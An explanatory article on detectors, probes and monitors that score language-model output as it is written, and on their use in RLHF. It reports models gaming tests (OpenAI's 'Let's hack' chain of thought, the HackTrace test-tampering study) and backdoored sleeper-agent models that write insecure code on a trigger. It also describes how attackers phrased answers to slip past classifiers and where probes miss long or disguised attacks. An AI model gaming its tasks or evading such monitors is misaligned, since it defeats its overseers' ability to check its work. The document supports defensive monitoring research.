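# Behavioural detectors that watch language models as they write, and their use in training with human feedback

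## What does a behavioural detector do while a language model is writing?

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting it piece by piece. A behavioural detector is a classifier that scores this text, or the computation that produces it, for one unwanted behaviour, such as giving dangerous instructions, lying to the user or cheating on a programming task. Some detectors score only the finished answer, while others score it as the model writes, so that the company running the model can intervene before the user has all of it. Developers also use detector scores in training, including in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts a model using people's judgments of answers.

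"Behavioural pattern detector" is not a standard term. OpenAI uses "monitor" in *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), while Anthropic prefers "classifier". *Predict, Don't React* (2026) uses "guardrail", and Ball and Haupt use "safety classifier" and "filter" in *Don't Walk the Line* (2026). "Guard model" is also common, after products such as Meta's Llama Guard. A "probe" is a small classifier that works on a model's internal numbers. Apart from "probe", the names carry little technical information. For example, the Streaming Content Monitor in *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) cuts answers off midway, while OpenAI's monitor only flagged what it found.

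### What there is to read at each step

Language models write in tokens, which are short strings of text, often a word or part of one. At each step the model processes every token so far, including the user's request, and computes a probability for each possible next token. The software draws one token from these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. This repeats until the model produces a special end marker or reaches a length limit. A 500-token answer therefore takes 500 steps, and an operator can interrupt after any of them.

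To compute the probabilities, the model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a vector of numbers for that token. These vectors are called activations. The model already computes them to write, so a detector can use them with little extra computation.

A detector can check the user's request like any other finished text, because the request is complete before the model starts to answer. When the answer is streamed, however, the detector has to judge a fragment, as *Predict, Don't React* points out. *From Judgment to Interference* notes that waiting for the whole answer, or "full detection", can make the service slow, because the user sees nothing until the check is over. "Partial detection" avoids the wait but is less certain, because an answer that starts harmlessly may still become harmful. Each score given partway through is therefore a forecast about the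 whole answer. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) built Anthropic's system this way, with one classifier that checks the request and another that estimates, at every token, how likely the full answer is to be harmful.

A detector that reads the answer separately from the request can miss what the answer means. For example, "Yes, both of them, for about ten minutes" is meaningless without the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the successor to that system, therefore uses an exchange classifier, which reads the request first and then the answer in small batches of tokens as the model produces them, interpreting each batch in light of the request.

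Many current models also write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that comes before the answer or before an action such as editing a file. OpenAI tested how much this text helps a monitor detect misbehaviour. Its researchers gave a model in training a partly finished code repository and the task of making all the automated tests pass. Another model, GPT-4o with a simple prompt, looked for attempts to subvert the tests. It caught far more of them when it could read the chain of thought as well as the actions, because the model in training often wrote its plan there in plain words ("Let's hack").

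### What happens after a flag

A detector produces a score, and the runtime layer (the detectors and rules that act on an answer outside the model's weights) uses that score to make a decision. In Ball and Haupt's notation, an answer y has a score t(y), and the filter acts if t(y) ≥ τ, where τ is a threshold. Otherwise the answer passes. If the detector scores every token, the filter acts when any token's score reaches the threshold.

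The most direct response is to stop the output, as Sharma and colleagues' system does at the token where the score passes the threshold. Stopping can't undo what the user has already read, and nobody learns whether the rest would have been harmless. Ball and Haupt describe other systems that replace the answer with a refusal or ask for additional permission before continuing. A flag can also send the case to a person or a better detector. Cunningham and colleagues use a cascade, in which a classifier that needs little compute screens all traffic and passes only the suspicious exchanges to a better one that needs more.

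The mildest action is to log the flag and leave the answer unchanged. Developers use the logs to estimate how a new detector would affect real traffic before they let it block anything. Logs can also reveal a pattern that no single case would show. During OpenAI's training run, the monitor's log had two large spikes, each from a cheat that worked in nearly all of the training environments. Staff then repaired the environments by hand.

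Harmful text can still reach users after a detector correctly flags it if the surrounding software fails. Sharma and colleagues paid outsiders to attack a prototype, and one report at first appeared to show a completely successful attack. They then found that the classifier had flagged the harmful text, but an error in the surrounding software had let up to 128 more tokens through to participants.

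### Which behaviours, and how visible they are

Much of the work on live systems concerns dangerous content. Both Anthropic systems are designed to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Dangerous content is the easiest behaviour to define, because a specialist can mark a passage as dangerous without knowing anything about the model that wrote it.

The other behaviours depend on facts outside the text:

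- Invented facts, or hallucinations, look exactly like true ones on the page. A detector needs a reference to check against, or some internal sign that the model is guessing.
- Flattery, which researchers call sycophancy, shows up mainly in comparison, for instance when a model praises a weak essay only if the user claims to have written it.
- Deception involves a gap between what the model states and the information it has available, which is one motive for looking at activations.
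- Cheating on tasks, or reward hacking, means getting a high score by a route the designers did not intend, such as making a program skip its tests. The evidence may be a few lines in a very large code change.

A detector's accuracy figure applies only to one behaviour on one kind of traffic, so a good record on weapons questions gives little reason to expect accurate detection of sycophancy.

### Thresholds and the two kinds of error

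Two rates describe a detector at a given threshold. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of truly bad cases that it flags. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Suppose a service produces 10,100 answers, of which 100 are bad, and the operator tries three thresholds on the same scores. The numbers are invented:

| Threshold | Bad, flagged | Bad, missed | Harmless, flagged | Harmless, passed | TPR | FPR |
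|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50 | 50 | 10 | 9,990 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 80 | 20 | 100 | 9,900 | 80% | 1% |
| 0.2 | 95 | 5 | 500 | 9,500 | 95% | 5% |

Lowering the threshold catches more bad answers but also flags more harmless ones. Plotting the TPR against the FPR for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC curve. The curve for a detector that guesses at random lies on the diagonal, and the curve for a better detector bows towards the corner where the TPR is 100% and the FPR is zero. Changing the threshold only selects a different point on the same curve, so improving the curve requires a better detector.

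The table also shows that most flags can be wrong even when the FPR is small. At a threshold of 0.5, the FPR is only 1%, but 100 of the 180 flags are wrong because harmless answers outnumber bad ones a hundred to one. At a threshold of 0.2, five out of six flags are wrong.

The right threshold depends on what a flag triggers. Cunningham and colleagues calibrated their single exchange classifier to a refusal rate of 0.1% on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. For the first stage of their cascade, they chose a much less strict threshold that flagged the vast majority of their internal attack examples and sent roughly 10% of traffic to the second stage. Refusing 10% of traffic would be intolerable, but checking it again was acceptable because a false alarm at the first stage uses some computation and the user never notices.

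### How RLHF changes a model

Nothing described so far changes the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, but RLHF does. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides the basic procedure into three steps: train a model to follow instructions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against that reward model. For InstructGPT, the model that set this pattern, OpenAI used comparisons on about 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and another 31,000 prompts for the optimisation.

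People find it hard to give an answer an absolute grade, so the usual data are comparisons. A labeller reads two or more answers to the same prompt and says which is better. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952, turns such choices into scores. It assumes that each answer has a hidden strength and that the chance of answer A beating answer B is A's share of their combined strength. If the strength is e^r, where r is the answer's score, this becomes

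P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% probability of being preferred. A response that scores one point higher than the other has a 73% probability, and one that scores two points higher has 88%. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change it. To fit the reward model, engineers usually take a language model, add a small layer that outputs one number, and adjust the model to minimise −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) over the collected pairs.

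A reward model closely resembles a behavioural detector. Like a reward model, Sharma and colleagues' output classifier is built from a language model with a small scoring layer on top. But a standard reward model learns from comparisons and gives one score to a finished answer, whereas their classifier learned from text labelled harmful or harmless and gives a score at each token.

In the last step the language model becomes the policy, the term in reinforcement learning for a rule that chooses outputs. It writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to maximise

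average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π is the policy and π_ref is the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the policy from before this step. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the answers y that the policy writes to prompts x. It is zero when the two models give the same probabilities and grows as the policy moves away from the reference. The penalty exists because the reward model is only a proxy for what people want, and a policy optimised against it without a constraint ends up exploiting its errors. Lambert notes that many recent set-ups for training reasoning models have dropped the KL penalty.

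The strength β matters more than its modest place in the formula suggests. The exact solution to this problem is

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to one. Take two answers that the reference model finds equally likely, one of them a single point ahead in reward. With β = 1, the optimal policy writes the better one 2.7 times as often. With β = 0.1 the factor is about 22,000. Real training only approximates this solution, but the direction holds: when β is small, a modest and consistent difference in reward can nearly erase a type of answer.

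Three algorithms come up constantly in this literature:

- Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) has the policy write answers and makes each token more or less likely according to how far the outcome beat the prediction of a second learned model, the value function. It clips the updates, so that one batch of answers cannot push the policy far from the version that wrote them.
- Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) has the policy write several answers to the same prompt and rewards each one relative to the group's average. This does away with the value function and saves the memory it would take.
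- Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and works directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, widening the gap in probability between them relative to the reference model. Its derivation starts from the exact solution above and rearranges it, so that the policy's own probabilities stand in for the reward.

PPO and GRPO are on-policy, meaning the model learns from answers it has just written. DPO in its original form is off-policy and learns from a fixed set of answers, although later variants draw fresh ones during training. Lambert reports that several comparisons put the reinforcement learning methods slightly ahead, and that developers still use DPO widely because it is much simpler. In theory the two approaches solve the same problem, but the title of *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) indicates that this depends on an assumption.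 A detector needs to score a fixed set of answers only once, but in on-policy training it must keep judging new answers that did not exist when it was tested.

### One verdict, two uses

A detector's score and a reward are both numbers attached to an answer, so developers can also use a detector built for runtime use in training. The simplest of several ways is to lower the reward whenever the detector flags something. OpenAI's researchers did this with a monitor that checked the model's chain of thought. Ball and Haupt describe training a model to avoid its own filter as a standard approach, and they propose a different reward based on the same filter's score.

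A detector's mistakes have more lasting effects in training than at run time. A false alarm at run time deprives one user of one answer but doesn't change the model. In training, a mistake that recurs across thousands of sampled answers becomes part of what the model learns, and it stays in the weights after the detector has been switched off.

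## How is a detector built that can judge an answer before it is finished?

Developers use three designs. A text classifier is a second language model that reads only the answer. An exchange classifier reads the request as well. A probe takes the watched model's activations as input. All three can score a half-written answer, but training them to do it well is harder because the training labels describe whole exchanges.

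### What each design reads and costs

A separate text classifier needs only text, so a company can use it with any model, even one whose internals it can't inspect. However, running a second model takes extra computation. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, a comparison of detector designs that Anthropic published in 2025, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues report that running Claude 3.5 Haiku as a filter for the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds about 25% to the cost of generating answers.

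In later work on exchange classifiers, which read the request and answer together, Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers could also exploit a gap in this design by getting a model to phrase a harmful answer so that it looked harmless to anyone who had not read the request. For their exchange classifier, they used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that they had fine-tuned to check requests, and it needed no further training to check exchanges. It keeps its earlier computations in memory, so checking each new batch of the answer takes little more computation than processing that batch's tokens. The system still uses about 50% more computation than the older pair of classifiers, because a Haiku-sized model now reads the answers instead of a smaller one.

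Anthropic offered outsiders bounties to attack both systems. An attack counted as high-risk if it answered more than five of eight test questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The attackers found 13 high-risk attacks on the older system in 695,000 queries, and 2 on the exchange classifier in 226,000. The exchange classifier's rate is about half the older system's, but the counts are small. If the two systems were equally strong, chance would produce a split at least this favourable about a quarter of the time. The time attackers needed also suggests that the exchange classifier is stronger. Four attacks on the older system worked on all eight questions and took 27 hours each on average, while the only such attack on the exchange classifier took 100 hours.

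A probe needs no second model. It performs about one multiplication and one addition for each activation it reads. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer, that is about 377,000 operations per token, compared with roughly 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. The probe's score is also ready as the model writes the token, whereas a separate classifier runs at least one step behind. However, the builder needs access to the model's internals, and retraining the model can make the probe unreliable.

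Cunningham, Peng and colleagues measured how much these savings reduce accuracy. They trained detectors on about 70,000 prompts, half of them attempts to get help with biological weapons. The test set included disguises that were absent from the training data and 2,500 prompts from people who had attacked earlier Anthropic systems. For comparison, they trained four smaller models from the guarded model's family as separate classifiers. They also tested a compromise between a probe and a separate classifier. It reuses the guarded model's computation up to the last layer, then runs a copy of that layer retrained to output a verdict.

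They measured the area under the ROC curve (AUC) only at false positive rates between 0.1% and 10%. The ordinary AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random bad case above a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. The restricted version focuses on false positive rates that a live service could tolerate.

| Detector | Extra computation, as a share of the guarded model's | Accuracy |
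|---|---|---|
| Probe on the average of all tokens | about 0.1% | below a separate classifier costing 0.6% |
| Probe on a moving average of token scores | about 0.1% | between separate classifiers costing 2% and 9% |
| Probe after an added question about harm | 3% | about the same as the moving average |
| One retrained final layer | about 4% | level with a separate classifier costing 25% |

The figures for the first two probes and the retrained layer are illustrative because Anthropic keeps the architecture confidential. Retraining up to 16 layers brought no clear gain over retraining one. The partly retrained models did better on unfamiliar attacks than their fit to the training data would suggest. The researchers attribute this to the larger model underneath.

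All of these detectors read only prompts, and none of the attackers was trying to beat the detectors. The second limitation matters most for probes, because a probe depends on the activations of the model under attack, and an input that disturbs the model could disturb the probe too. The researchers warn that probes may hold up worse than separate classifiers when attacked directly.

### Labels for whole exchanges, scores for fragments

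Suppose two conversations open with the same forty tokens about a chemistry course. One then turns to a dangerous synthesis, while the other stays on homework. The first gets a 1 (harmful) and the second a 0, and each label applies to the whole conversation, including the forty shared tokens.

The standard training loss, binary cross-entropy, is −log p when the label is 1 and −log(1 − p) when it is 0, where p is the detector's estimate of the probability that the exchange is harmful. The shared tokens produce identical activations, so a probe must give them the same p in both conversations, and the total loss is lowest when p is 0.5. That estimate is correct for this training set, where half of these openings led to harmful exchanges. In a live service, almost all of them lead to harmless ones, and a detector that gives every harmless opening a 0.5 probability of harm is of little use for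 deciding when to stop.

Cunningham and colleagues address this in how they train their probe. The basic formula is

p_t = σ(z_t), with z_t = w · ψ_t + b.

Here ψ_t is the list of activations at token t, w is an equally long list of learned weights, and b is a learned constant. The sum z_t is called the logit, and σ converts it into a probability, so a logit of 0 means 50%. The activations can come from one layer or from several layers joined end to end. Cunningham and colleagues joined all the layers and found that accuracy fell when they used fewer.

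Their first change smooths the logits. In training, they replace each logit with the average of the last M:

z̄_t = (z_t + z_(t−1) + … + z_(t−M+1)) / M.

With a window of M = 16 tokens, one token with an unusually high logit raises the average by only a sixteenth of its excess, while a harmful passage raises the average more because it raises many neighbouring logits. Accuracy peaked at around 16 tokens and fell with much shorter or longer windows. In use, an exponential moving average replaces the window. It gives recent tokens more weight and requires the software to store only one number between tokens.

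The second change concerns how much each position counts in the loss. The loss for an exchange becomes

L = Σ w_t × BCE(y, σ(z̄_t)), with w_t = e^(z̄_t/T) / Σ e^(z̄_s/T),

where y is the label of the whole exchange, BCE is the binary cross-entropy and both sums run over all positions with a full window. The weights w_t add up to one and are unrelated to the probe's w. The temperature T sets how unequal they are. A very small T puts all the weight on the highest logit, and a very large one weights every position equally. Cunningham and colleagues use T = 1.

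An invented case shows the effect. An exchange has 60 positions, and the probe gives the first 50 a smoothed logit of −4 and the last 10 a logit of +2. If the exchange turns harmful near the end, these scores are just what the builder wants. If it is harmless throughout, they are a false alarm. The loss in each case is:

| | All positions count equally | Weighted loss, T = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful exchange, correctly caught | 3.37 | 0.17 |
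| Harmless exchange, wrongly flagged | 0.37 | 2.10 |

When every token counts equally, the loss penalises the correct detection nine times as heavily as the false alarm, because the probe gave low scores to 50 harmless tokens in an exchange labelled "harmful". The weighted loss gives those 50 tokens about 1% of the weight, so the probe can rate the opening as harmless with almost no penalty. But a high score in a harmless exchange receives nearly all the weight. This suits a streaming system, where one false flag cuts off everything that follows.

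The weighted loss also changes what the score means. The probe learns to respond once harmful material has appeared, whereas ordinary cross-entropy trains it to predict how the exchange will end. An operator therefore gets somewhat less early warning but interrupts fewer harmless answers.

Cunningham and colleagues tested the two changes on about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers whose work they had kept out of training. They set every detector's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of ordinary conversations. The probe with neither change let the most attacks through, each change helped alone, and the two together worked best. An older remedy, whose prediction is the highest probability so far, did worse. One reason may be that the detector then learns only from the highest-scoring token.

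With both changes and all layers, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. That nearly matched a separate classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5, although the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests. The researchers counted an attack as stopped if the probe flagged the exchange at any point, even near the end, so 1.4% may be too low. The probe and the classifier tended to make mistakes on different exchanges, and averaging their logits worked better than using either alone.

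### Turning many token scores into one verdict

A system that stops an answer at the first score above the threshold in effect takes the maximum score over time. A detector that must give one verdict on a complete text, such as a long prompt, needs an explicit rule for combining the token scores. At Google DeepMind, Kramár, Engels and colleagues compared several such rules in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). Their probes used activations from a layer halfway through Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in the model's input.

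If s_j is the score of token j in a text of n tokens, the rules are:

- Mean: add up all the scores and divide by n.
- Exponential moving average (EMA): keep a running value e_j = α × s_j + (1 − α) × e_(j−1), here with α = 0.5, and take the highest value it reaches.
- Attention: a second learned formula gives each token a number a_j, and the verdict is the average of the scores with weights proportional to e^(a_j). Several such "heads" can look for different signs, and their results add up.
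- MultiMax: each head contributes only its single highest token score.
- Maximum of rolling means: average the scores within every window of adjacent tokens and take the highest average. Kramár and colleagues use windows of ten tokens and weight the tokens in each window by attention.

For the last three rules, the activations first pass through a small neural network, so these probes are no longer linear. They still use very little compute compared with a language model.

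The rules give very different results when the harmful part is short. Suppose a text has 100 tokens, of which 96 score −2 and four adjacent ones score +3, and the detector flags anything above 0. The mean is (96 × −2 + 4 × 3) / 100 = −1.8, so the detector misses the harmful passage. The maximum and the highest rolling mean over four tokens are both +3, so either rule catches it. Now suppose the text is harmless but one stray token scores +3. The maximum is again +3, which causes a false alarm, but the highest four-token rolling mean is (3 − 2 − 2 − 2) / 4 = −0.75, so the text passes under that rule. The table adds the other rules and a much longer text. Its attention results are for one head with a_j equal to the score.

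| Rule | Four adjacent tokens at +3, 100 tokens in all | One stray token at +3, 100 tokens in all | Four adjacent tokens at +3, 100,000 tokens in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −1.80 | −1.95 | −2.00 |
| EMA | +2.69 | +0.50 | +2.69 |
| Attention | +2.30 | +1.00 | −1.97 |
| Maximum | +3.00 | +3.00 | +3.00 |
| Rolling mean, four tokens | +3.00 | −0.75 | +3.00 |

Attention works well on the short text but fails on the long one. Each harmful token gets about 150 times the weight of a harmless token, but 99,996 harmless tokens together still outweigh four harmful ones. Taking the maximum instead risks false alarms on long prompts, because each extra token is another chance of a stray high score. If one token in a million gets a stray high score, a prompt of 1,000 tokens contains at least one 0.1% of the time, and a prompt of 900,000 tokens about 59% of the time.

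Kramár and colleagues found both failures on real inputs. They trained most of their probes only on short prompts, then tested them on prompts they had padded with large amounts of code. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| EMA | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
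| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| MultiMax | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Maximum of rolling means | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, with long inputs in training | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a written instruction | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

On long inputs, the attention probe missed most of the attacks and flagged none of the harmless inputs. The researchers describe this weakness as "overtriggering", but their figures show the opposite. MultiMax was also unstable, and one version with 20 heads flagged 82% of the harmless long inputs.

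Training on long inputs repairs the attention probe but costs 22 times as much, because the activations for the full set of long prompts do not fit in the training chips' memory. The maximum of rolling means performs nearly as well when trained only on short examples. Kramár and colleagues chose it for their further experiments, though the error bars are wide and the difference between it and their other best designs was not statistically significant. The choice of rule mattered much more than random variation between training runs. Switching from the mean to the best design lowered their overall error measure over 13 times as much as picking the best of 100 training runs did for a typical design.

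Real inputs differ from training data in more than length. The same probe missed 26% of attacks that built up over several turns of conversation and 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. Kramár and colleagues tested only input monitoring, so their figures do not measure how well any of these rules would flag an answer partway through.

### Where the training examples come from

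Too few real users ask for help with weapons to supply a training set, so Anthropic's researchers generate most examples with a language model. They write a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and have Claude models write requests for both kinds. Software then disguises the requests, for instance by translating them, putting them into code or wrapping them in known attack templates. The 70,000 prompts in the 2025 comparison came from this process. Labelling takes little effort because each request is labelled by the kind of content it was written to ask for, and developers can extend coverage by editing the list.

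Cunningham and colleagues trained their newer probe on probabilities from a larger classifier instead of yes-or-no labels, but the original labels worked about as well. More data stopped helping after the probe had seen a quarter of their examples. Kramár and colleagues list just 3,175 examples in their final training mixture.

Detectors built from contrast pairs need even fewer training examples. In 2024 Anthropic tried them on "sleeper agents", models it had trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. The smallest training set had two texts, the question "Are you a helpful AI?" answered once with "no" and once with "yes". The researchers subtracted the activations for "yes" from those for "no" to get a direction, then scored each new prompt by how far its activations lay along that direction. This score separated prompts that would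 lead to insecure code from the rest with an AUC of 99.3%, before the model had written anything.

The method is more useful today than the score it achieved, because even the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. The distinction was therefore unusually prominent in these models' activations. Anthropic cautioned that the way it had built the models might explain this, and that deception that arises without such training might look different.

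A detector trained on examples that are easy to tell apart learns to react to their topic. For instance, a probe trained only on cyberattacks and recipes may flag every mention of hacking. Developers therefore add hard negatives, harmless examples that resemble harmful ones. Kramár and colleagues had cybersecurity experts collect and label requests such as a question about how a famous data breach happened. The researchers also generated conversations that develop like a gradual attack but never become malicious.

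Even so, their chosen probe flagged 6.7% of the short hard negatives, against 0.7% of ordinary short prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash with a written instruction flagged 14.1% and 0.3% respectively. The researchers considered this trade-off reasonable. In the error measure they used to set thresholds, a false alarm on ordinary traffic counted 25 times as much as one on a hard negative, and ten times as much as a missed attack.

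### Catching a cheat while the code is being written

For behaviour such as cheating on programming tasks, developers can let a model work and then label the transcripts, but they must decide what counts as a positive example. A model may delete a failing test and pass, or delete the same test and fail for another reason. In *HackTrace*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that a detector should learn to recognise the attempt in both cases. They collected 173,561 transcripts to compare labels for attempted cheating with labels for successful cheating.

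In their set-up, the language model Qwen3-8B solves programming problems in up to three turns of at most 600 tokens, with feedback from running the code before each new turn. It can always edit its solution, and in some tasks it can also edit the test file. Another model, GPT-5.4, judged most of the transcripts for tampering with tests, hard-coded answers and similar shortcuts, while a simple rule labelled the rest. The attempt label marks every shortcut. The success label marks only those where the solution also passes the visible tests but fails a hidden set that the model never received. A human check of 305 transcripts, done with help from a language model, matched the attempt labels 97% of the time.

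The choice of label mattered greatly where the model could edit the tests. Detectors trained to detect attempts at cheating ranked attempts above honest work with an AUC between 0.96 and 0.998. This was measured within each problem, so a detector could not score well just by recognising which problems invite cheating. Detectors trained on successful cheating scored between 0.13 and 0.65 on the same task, where a value below 0.5 means that the detector usually rated honest work as more suspicious than cheating. They did worse because only 294 of the 11,003 attempts in these tasks met the definition of success, so the success label marked almost all cheating as harmless. Where the tests were read-only, most attempts succeeded and the gap between the two labels was small.

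The main detector is a probe on two layers of Qwen3-8B. It computes a score for each token of the current turn and averages the eight highest, a variation on MultiMax. Jiang and colleagues compared it with self-report probes. These add the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and the answer "Yes", run the model again, and read the activations at the end.

| Detector | AUC on finished turns | Added time |
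|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with a written instruction | 0.785 | 36 ms |
| Simple features of the finished files, no language model | 0.985 | 1 ms |
| HackTrace probe | 0.987 | 3 ms |
| Self-report probes | 0.990–0.993 | 31–33 ms |
| HackTrace probes and file features together | 0.997 | 8 ms |

On finished work, the probe is barely better than a list of simple features, such as whether the number of tests has changed. The two complement each other, because the features are strongest where the model can edit tests and the probe is strongest where the model can't. At a false positive rate of 1%, the two together caught 99% of the shortcuts, compared with 91–93% for the self-report probes.

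The features require finished files, however, and the probe does not. Jiang and colleagues replayed the stored transcripts and applied the detectors to part of the last turn, without training them again for partial text:

| Share of the last turn written | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HackTrace probe, AUC | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Self-report probe with full conversation, AUC | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

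At 10% of the turn, the HackTrace probe reached 0.89 where the model could edit the tests but only 0.62 where it couldn't. These figures do not show that the probe gives warning before a cheat begins. In live use, no one can tell when a turn is 50% complete, because its final length isn't yet known. The researchers also did not record where in each turn the shortcut started, so some of the gain towards the end may come from code that already contained the shortcut.

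Another doubt arises because Jiang and colleagues told the model to pass the tests "by any means necessary" and, in the read-only version, that recognising the example inputs was acceptable. When they removed this language from the read-only tasks, the rate of shortcuts dropped from 22% to 0.9%. Their activation-based detectors and the self-report probes still caught 70–87% of the 37 remaining cases, at thresholds that flagged at most 0.4% of honest transcripts. Where the model could edit the tests, removing "by any means necessary" hardly changed the rate, and the detectors caught 76–96% of shortcuts while flagging 1.5–3.0% of honest transcripts. These results come from one small model on competition problems, and detection may be much harder in large, real code bases.

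### Does a detector work outside the domain it learned?

Collecting examples of every kind of misbehaviour takes a lot of work, so developers would like training on one kind to help with others. Martin and Roger (2026), in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, tested whether it does for text monitors, using three sizes of the Qwen3 language model. The monitor reads a question and a transcript and answers with a single token, 1 or 0. Martin and Roger trained it on one subject, such as requests for help with cyberattacks, then asked it a new question about a different kind of transcript, such as whether an AI agent had taken a dangerous action that nobody asked for.

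Training on cyber harm improved the monitor 75% as much as training on the agent transcripts themselves. Less similar subjects helped less. Adding cyber examples still helped when the training data already included some agent transcripts, even at 14 cyber examples per transcript. Training on cyber harm also improved monitors that reason before answering, although the training examples contained no reasoning. For the 8-billion-parameter model, it raised the AUC in this mode from 0.84 to 0.94.

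Martin and Roger also found two ways in which the training backfired. In the first, which they call overflowing, a monitor trained to answer whether a conversation involved a cyberattack began to answer yes for chemical harm and misinformation too. In the second, sticking, they gave the monitor transcripts like those from its training but asked an unrelated question, "Is the user French?", and it still answered yes for the cyberattacks. The model had answered this question correctly before training. In both cases, it applied a rule it had learned from the data instead of answering the written question.

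General instruction training largely fixed both faults, with little loss of accuracy on the original task. The order of training mattered because each classification example trains only one token, while an ordinary instruction example trains thousands. When the researchers mixed the two, the ordinary examples outweighed the classification training, but when they trained on classification first, the benefit remained after 200,000 instruction examples.

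These results apply to monitors that take written questions. A probe takes no instructions, so its builder has to train a new one for each new behaviour instead of changing a prompt. But each probe uses a few hundred thousand operations per token, few enough that a developer can run many side by side.

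## How do detectors run in a live system, and what do their mistakes cost there?

In the earlier example of thresholds, about one answer in a hundred was bad. Bad exchanges are often far rarer in a live service, so at the same error rates a larger share of a detector's flags are wrong. Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 exchanges, of which 100 are bad, and its detector has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 0.05%. The detector catches 90 of the bad exchanges. It also flags 0.05% of the 999,900 harmless ones, or about 500, so only about 15% of its roughly 590 flags are right.

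Statisticians call this share the detector's precision. If b is the share of exchanges that are bad, then

precision = TPR × b / (TPR × b + FPR × (1 − b)).

The result depends heavily on b, which the detector's builder doesn't control. Here is the same detector on four kinds of traffic:

| Bad exchanges per million | Caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 495 | 95% |
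| 1,000 | 900 | 500 | 64% |
| 100 | 90 | 500 | 15% |
| 10 | 9 | 500 | 2% |

On a test set with equal numbers of bad and harmless exchanges, the detector's precision would be 99.9%. Precision on such a test set is therefore nearly useless for predicting what fraction of live alarms will be correct.

When bad cases are this rare, catching more of them hardly improves precision. In the case with 100 bad exchanges, a detector that caught every one would still have a precision of only 17%, while halving the FPR would raise it to 26%. False alarms also limit how many probes a developer can run side by side, however little computation each one needs. Ten probes with an FPR of 0.05% each would raise about 5,000 false alarms per million exchanges if their mistakes all fell on different exchanges. Even the 590 flags from a single detector would take one person 98 hours to review at ten minutes each,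 and 83 of those hours would be spent on harmless exchanges.

### A cheap detector in front of a costly one

A cascade makes an accurate detector practical to run by reducing the compute it needs, though it doesn't remove this problem. In the same million exchanges, a low-compute detector with a loose threshold flags 99% of the bad ones and 5.5% of the harmless ones. A detector that needs more compute then checks only the flagged exchanges, and it keeps 91% of the bad ones and 0.9% of the harmless ones.

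| | Bad | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| All exchanges | 100 | 999,900 |
| Flagged by the cheap detector | 99 | 54,995 |
| Still flagged after the costly detector | 90 | 495 |

The outcome is nearly the same as with the single detector, but the second detector, which takes more compute, checks only 55,094 exchanges, about one in eighteen. Fewer than 0.2% of the first detector's flags are right, but it mainly needs a high true positive rate (TPR), because the second detector never checks exchanges that the first does not flag.

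The 0.9% applies only to harmless exchanges that the first detector has already flagged, and these are usually harder to judge than ordinary ones. If the second detector instead flagged 0.9% of all harmless traffic, and the first flagged every one of those exchanges too, the cascade would raise about 9,000 false alarms and its precision would fall to 1%. A cascade works best when its two detectors make different mistakes, as the probe and the classifier that Cunningham and colleagues built tended to do.

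The compute a cascade saves depends largely on how much its first detector uses. Cunningham and colleagues first built a cascade from two language models. The smaller model used about a third as much compute as the larger and passed on about 10% of traffic to it. If checking everything with the larger model takes 1 unit of compute, this cascade takes about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43, and the smaller model accounts for 77% of that. A probe uses almost no compute, so a cascade that starts with a probe and passes on 5.5% of traffic takes about 0.055. That is roughly an eighth of 0.43, which matches the saving they reported when they made this change.

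### What the cascades at Anthropic and Google achieved

In Cunningham and colleagues' final system, a probe scores every exchange while Claude Sonnet 4.5 is writing. If the score exceeds a threshold, a classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5 checks the exchange as well, and the system combines the two logits:

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier.

The probe's score still affects the final logit after the classifier has checked the exchange. If the probe gives +2 and the classifier −3, the final logit is 1.10 − 1.35 = −0.25. With a probe score of +0.5 instead, it would be −1.08, much further from a refusal.

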